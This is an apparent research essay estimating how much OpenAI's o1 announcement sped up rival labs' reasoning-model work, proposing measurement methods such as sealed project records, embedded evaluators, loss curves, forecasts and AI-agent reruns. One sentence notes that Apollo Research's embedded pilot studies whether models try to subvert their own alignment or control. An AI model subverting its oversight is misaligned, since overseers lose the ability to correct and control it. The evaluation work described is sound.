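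DeepSeek later told the referees of the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure, but other labs' attempts to replicate the work had persuaded him that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. These replications show that DeepSeek didn't need such examples to build R1, but it may still have used some, and doing so could have saved time.

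DeepSeek did acknowledge that OpenAI's models had influenced its own indirectly. Its base model was trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company also says that the base model's training data included a significant volume of reasoning, which helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. However, most of the OpenAI-generated text on the web must have come from models older than o1, and OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought. DeepSeek would have had nearly all of this material even if OpenAI had never released o1, so the material's influence should not count toward the time that o1 saved.

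### Why DeepSeek's time saved is harder to bound

A senior Google researcher has described when the company formed its groups and how long they took. We have no comparable account from DeepSeek, so we don't know whether it moved people to work on reasoning in September 2024 or had already planned to use GRPO on a large scale.

At one extreme, o1 may have saved DeepSeek no time on R1. DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, the base of a model it released in December 2024, so it probably couldn't have finished R1 much earlier, however much o1 inspired it. If DeepSeek was always going to apply reinforcement learning to V3-Base as soon as that model was ready, R1 would have come out in January anyway. The November preview makes this more plausible, because it is evidence that the technique was working before V3's release.

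At the other extreme, without o1 DeepSeek might have kept using GRPO to make short solutions more accurate and never trained a model long enough for long chains of thought to emerge. R1-Zero needed a strong base model, thousands of training steps and a length limit high enough for very long answers, and a lab that expected little from the experiment could have stopped too soon. In that case, o1 could have saved DeepSeek a year or more.

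Later models don't help narrow the range, because DeepSeek published its method for R1 in January 2025 and other labs could follow it from then on. Sun said that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. The release date of a reasoning model built after DeepSeek's paper is therefore very weak evidence of how much time o1 saved anyone.

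## How a better estimate could be made

Nobody knows when DeepSeek would have moved people to work on reasoning models without OpenAI's news. An invented example shows how much depends on that date. Suppose a rival has 12 months of work left at its present pace. A demonstration makes it double its effort at once, which doubles its speed, so it finishes in 6 months. If it would otherwise have kept to its old pace, the demonstration saved it 6 months. If its own results would have led it to double its effort after 3 months anyway, it would have done the remaining 9 months' work in 4.5 months and finished after 7.5, so the demonstration saved it only 1.5 months.

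In general, if the news multiplies a rival's speed by $k$, and the rival would otherwise have made the same change $\tau$ months later,

$$\text{time saved} = \tau\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right),$$

provided the rival would have made the change before it finished. The amount of work left drops out. A rival with 30 months of work left would also save 1.5 months, and no rival can save more time than the news brought its decision forward.

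Outsiders can sometimes guess $k$ from a lab's hiring or its use of chips. $\tau$ is much harder to find because it depends on a decision the lab never got the chance to make.

### Records that labs seal and open later

The most direct evidence would be a lab's own plans from just before the announcement. Each month, labs could give an outside body a list of their research projects, including the staff and compute assigned to each, the milestones reached and the expected dates of the next ones. The body would keep these lists secret for perhaps two years. The Protein Data Bank does something similar with unpublished structures, which allowed Hill and Stein to count teams that lost a race.

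Researchers could then compare a lab's last plan before the news with what it did afterward. If Google had already planned in August 2024 to form a large reasoning group in November, o1 brought that forward by at most two months. If Google had assigned a few people to reasoning and set no date for reviewing that decision, $\tau$ could be long, and the records alone wouldn't show how long.

Projects also run late. Earlier deposits would help to correct for that, since a lab whose projects usually take 50% longer than planned would probably have taken nine months to reach a milestone it planned to reach in six. A worse problem is that a lab expecting historians to read its deposits has a reason to list every idea as an active project, so it can later claim to have had the idea first. Staffing and compute records would be harder to fake than a list of ideas.

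Labs may already make some of the measurements that such a record would need. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at how labs track improvements in their training methods. In an example with made-up numbers, a company trains a model in 2026 with $3\times10^{25}$ arithmetic operations and estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ to do as well, so its methods have become about 3.3 times as efficient. If efficiency grew faster after a rival's announcement, the company's research may have sped up.

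But some methods help more at larger scales, so a company that only bought more chips after the announcement would also seem to have improved its research. To avoid this, Davidson suggests a second calculation, in which the company tests the new methods with the old amount of compute. In the example, this reduces the gain to 2.5 times. A sealed record should include both numbers.

### What outsiders can see now

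Since October 2026, some outsiders have been well placed to collect such records. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

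METR has already examined Anthropic's records for a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR received internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers, from August 12 to October 29. It also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. That date is close to a working date, and it exists even for models Anthropic never released. With a series of such dates from several labs, we could measure release gaps without the distortion from delayed launches.

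Readers of the report can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could learn a lot from its records, though the redacted details presumably include methods as well as results. Sealing the records for two years would partly address this concern, because most technical details lose their value to competitors in that time.

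OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it falls short of the promise.

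Neither company set up its program to measure demonstration effects, but an evaluator with employee-like access could collect much of the necessary data with little effort by saving a copy of the research schedule and compute allocation each month. METR now has agreements with both companies, so it could in principle compare a leader's records with a follower's, if both allowed it. It would also have to make sure its staff didn't carry news from one lab to the other.

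### A long series from inside a lab

OpenAI has published one internal series that goes back years, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, it is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

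Cotra and Denain (2026), in the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A break like this shows roughly when to look for causes much better than a list of launches does.

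It doesn't identify the cause, though. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the pace jumped because OpenAI fixed its problems and applied its accumulated research using compute it already had, without any news from a rival. The decisions that mattered would also date from an earlier year, so a search for an influential announcement in the weeks before February would miss whatever prompted them.

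Loss can help even with dating a change only if the change was in pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training, and that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Even if Google had published a similar series, we could not have used it to find out whether o1 sped up Google's work on reasoning.

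Some indexes of capability show no break where OpenAI's loss shows one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. Researchers studying demonstration effects would therefore need to choose their measure before looking at the results. They would also need each model's training compute, which OpenAI left out and Raschka would like to see. Without it, they couldn't tell whether a gain came from better research or more compute.

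Anthropic also published its loss curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), twelve days after OpenAI published its own. Labs use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so their loss levels are hard to compare. The dates of any breaks in the curves are easier to compare, as long as each lab measures its own models consistently. But publishing a curve is itself a demonstration. Pachocki acknowledged that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and a lab that had lost interest in pre-training could learn from the graph that large gains were still available.

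### Labs that already had the technique

A lab that already has a technique working learns little about feasibility when a competitor reveals it. Its pace afterward can therefore help estimate how fast other labs would have progressed without the news. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two groups of labs both gain 10 points a year on some index before a release. Afterward, the labs that already had the technique gain 14 points a year and the others gain 18. New chips and other causes that affect both groups explain the rise from 10 to 14, and the demonstration explains the rest. The second group is then about 1.3 times as fast as it would have been without the demonstration, which would save about 2.7 months on a project that would otherwise take a year.

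This comparison requires a measure of each lab's progress before and after the release, and a record of which labs already had the technique. Launch dates are a poor guide to who had it, as Claude and LaMDA showed, so sealed records would probably be necessary. With only a handful of leading labs, one company's reorganization could also change the result. Labs that already had the technique may respond to the release too. If a competitor's success persuades them to put more people on the technique, their acceleration will look like the effect of a common cause, and the comparison will underestimate the demonstration effect.

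A comment by nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, comes closest to a real attempt at such an estimate. It looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that the later change was the same speed-up from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

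If o1 sped up Anthropic's research, the effect was too small or too slow to show in Anthropic's public scores for about a year. This is mild evidence against a large, immediate demonstration effect on a strong lab. But there are few public models, their scores are noisy, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the technique it had in September 2024.

Deciding what the release changed is also difficult. Epoch AI notes that in the same few months, developers used more compute for answering questions, relied more on reinforcement learning and had their models write out their reasoning. It found an acceleration around that time, but not on an index made from WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. A comparison using only that test would have missed the acceleration.

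### Forecasts on either side of an announcement

Forecasters could estimate a rival's release date every week, and researchers could compare the last forecast before a demonstration with the first one after it. The forecasts would have to run continuously because, as with Mythos, news may leak before the announcement. This method needs no access to the labs, and researchers could judge how far to trust the forecasters from their record on earlier releases.

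Suppose forecasters expect a rival to match some result in 14 months, and after the announcement they expect it in 8. The six-month change combines any real acceleration with any correction to their original forecast. The announcement may have taught them that the problem was easier than they thought, in which case the rival was always going to finish sooner than they had expected, so we can't conclude that the news saved the rival six months.

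Asking forecasters conditional questions in advance helps less than it seems to. They could give two dates for a Google release, one assuming that OpenAI releases by March and one assuming that it doesn't. But an OpenAI release by March would again be a sign that the problem was easy, so the two dates would differ even if Google ignored OpenAI completely.

A lab with a finished result could remove this difficulty by tossing a coin to decide whether to announce now or in two months. Forecasters who knew about the coin, but not how it had landed, would predict when the rival would match the result under each outcome. A coin toss carries no information about how hard the problem is, so the difference between the two dates would be their estimate of the announcement's effect. The difference should be no more than two months, the length of the delay. The lab would have to keep the result from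 leaking while forecasters knew it existed, which may be the least realistic part of the plan.

Even then, researchers could check only one of the two forecasts against what happened. They would have to repeat the exercise over many releases to find out how well forecasters judge the difference.

### Asking AI agents to make a discovery again

No one can rerun 2024 with Google's researchers unaware of o1, but experimenters could rerun a research problem with AI agents that initially know nothing of the original discovery. They would tell half the agents that someone had made the discovery, but not how, and then compare how much time or compute each group needed to make it.

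AI agents already contribute to public research contests. *Notes*, METR's index of its informal research, lists an April 2026 analysis of what people and agents had each contributed to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants improve the record step by step, so the contest has produced a series of dated discoveries that agents could try to make again. The analysis did not test demonstration effects, because nobody had hidden the earlier results from some agents and shown them to others.

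Hiding a discovery from an agent is difficult because the agent may have read about it in its training data, and it can use what it read even if its instructions tell it not to. Researchers can instead train a model only on text from before the discovery and ask it to find the later result. For results from a century ago, there is far less text to learn from, so a failure might mean only that the model is weak. For o1, there is plenty of text from before September 2024, but agents capable of doing the research are usually reasoning models themselves, so their own way of working would reveal much of the answer even if they had never been told about o1.

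A better estimate would use a discovery that a lab has made but not yet published. Models that finished training before the discovery can't have read about it. The lab could run the experiment in the weeks before its announcement and learn something about how much the announcement would help its competitors.

The agents would also need a choice of projects. Telling every agent to work on one problem would reveal that the problem is worth working on, so the experiment would measure the same thing the Kaggle leaderboards did. Researchers could instead give each agent a fixed compute budget and a dozen plausible approaches, then measure how quickly each group moved its budget to the approach that works. The time the uninformed agents took to do so would be the agents' version of $\tau$.

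A precise estimate would require many runs. If finishing times vary as widely as they do with a constant hazard rate, then with 50 successes in each group, a measured doubling of speed could reflect a true speedup of anywhere from about 1.4 to 3 times. To distinguish an effect as small as the 5% on Kaggle from zero, researchers would need more than 3,000 successes in each group. They can afford that many on small problems, but not on problems that cost nearly as much as training a leading model.

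It is hard to know how well the results would carry over to companies. Agents don't have budgets to defend or executives to persuade, and at DeepMind before GPT-3, it was the organization that needed prompting to act. So agents might respond less to the news than a lab would. But they might respond more, since they tend to follow whatever their instructions mention.

### Combining weak evidence into a range

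Until someone does such studies, estimates will have to combine the kinds of evidence in the earlier sections. Averaging the available figures, as Cottier did for GPT-3, can produce a number that none of the methods supports. Varying the two quantities in the formula at the start of this section is more informative. The table gives the months saved by a rival with at least a year of work left.

| Months until the rival would have changed priorities anyway | Speed × 1.5 | Speed × 2 | Speed × 4 |
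|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The next step is to assign probabilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the rival was already working at full strength and saved no time, and the twelve cases in the table share the remaining 60% equally. The average saving is then 1.7 months, but the median is only about half a month, and there is a 10% chance of saving six months or more. If the 40% is lowered to 10%, the median rises to two months. Reporting only the average would hide how much the estimate depends on that one probability.

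Documents and testimony can then update these probabilities, as in process tracing, but evidence with a common origin counts only once. If four estimates each have a margin of error of 10 months and their errors are independent, their average has a margin of 5 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the estimates share data or sources, the margin is about 8 months.

METR's work on Anthropic shows how much an estimate can depend on seemingly technical assumptions. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found Anthropic's models improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted about equally well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the same graph with a one-time jump when the Mythos models arrived, and the slope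 was then only 1.63 times the earlier one. If a demonstration had caused a speedup like this, it would have saved about one month on a year's work at 1.1 times the earlier rate, and almost eight months at 2.9 times.

The assumptions to vary when estimating a lab's response to a rival's release include the choice of trend line, the day the lab learned of the release, how much extra staff and chips speed up its work, whether to count from the date its own system worked or the date it launched, and how soon another lab would have brought the same news. The date on which the lab would have changed its priorities on its own should have the widest range, since there is almost no evidence about it for most labs.
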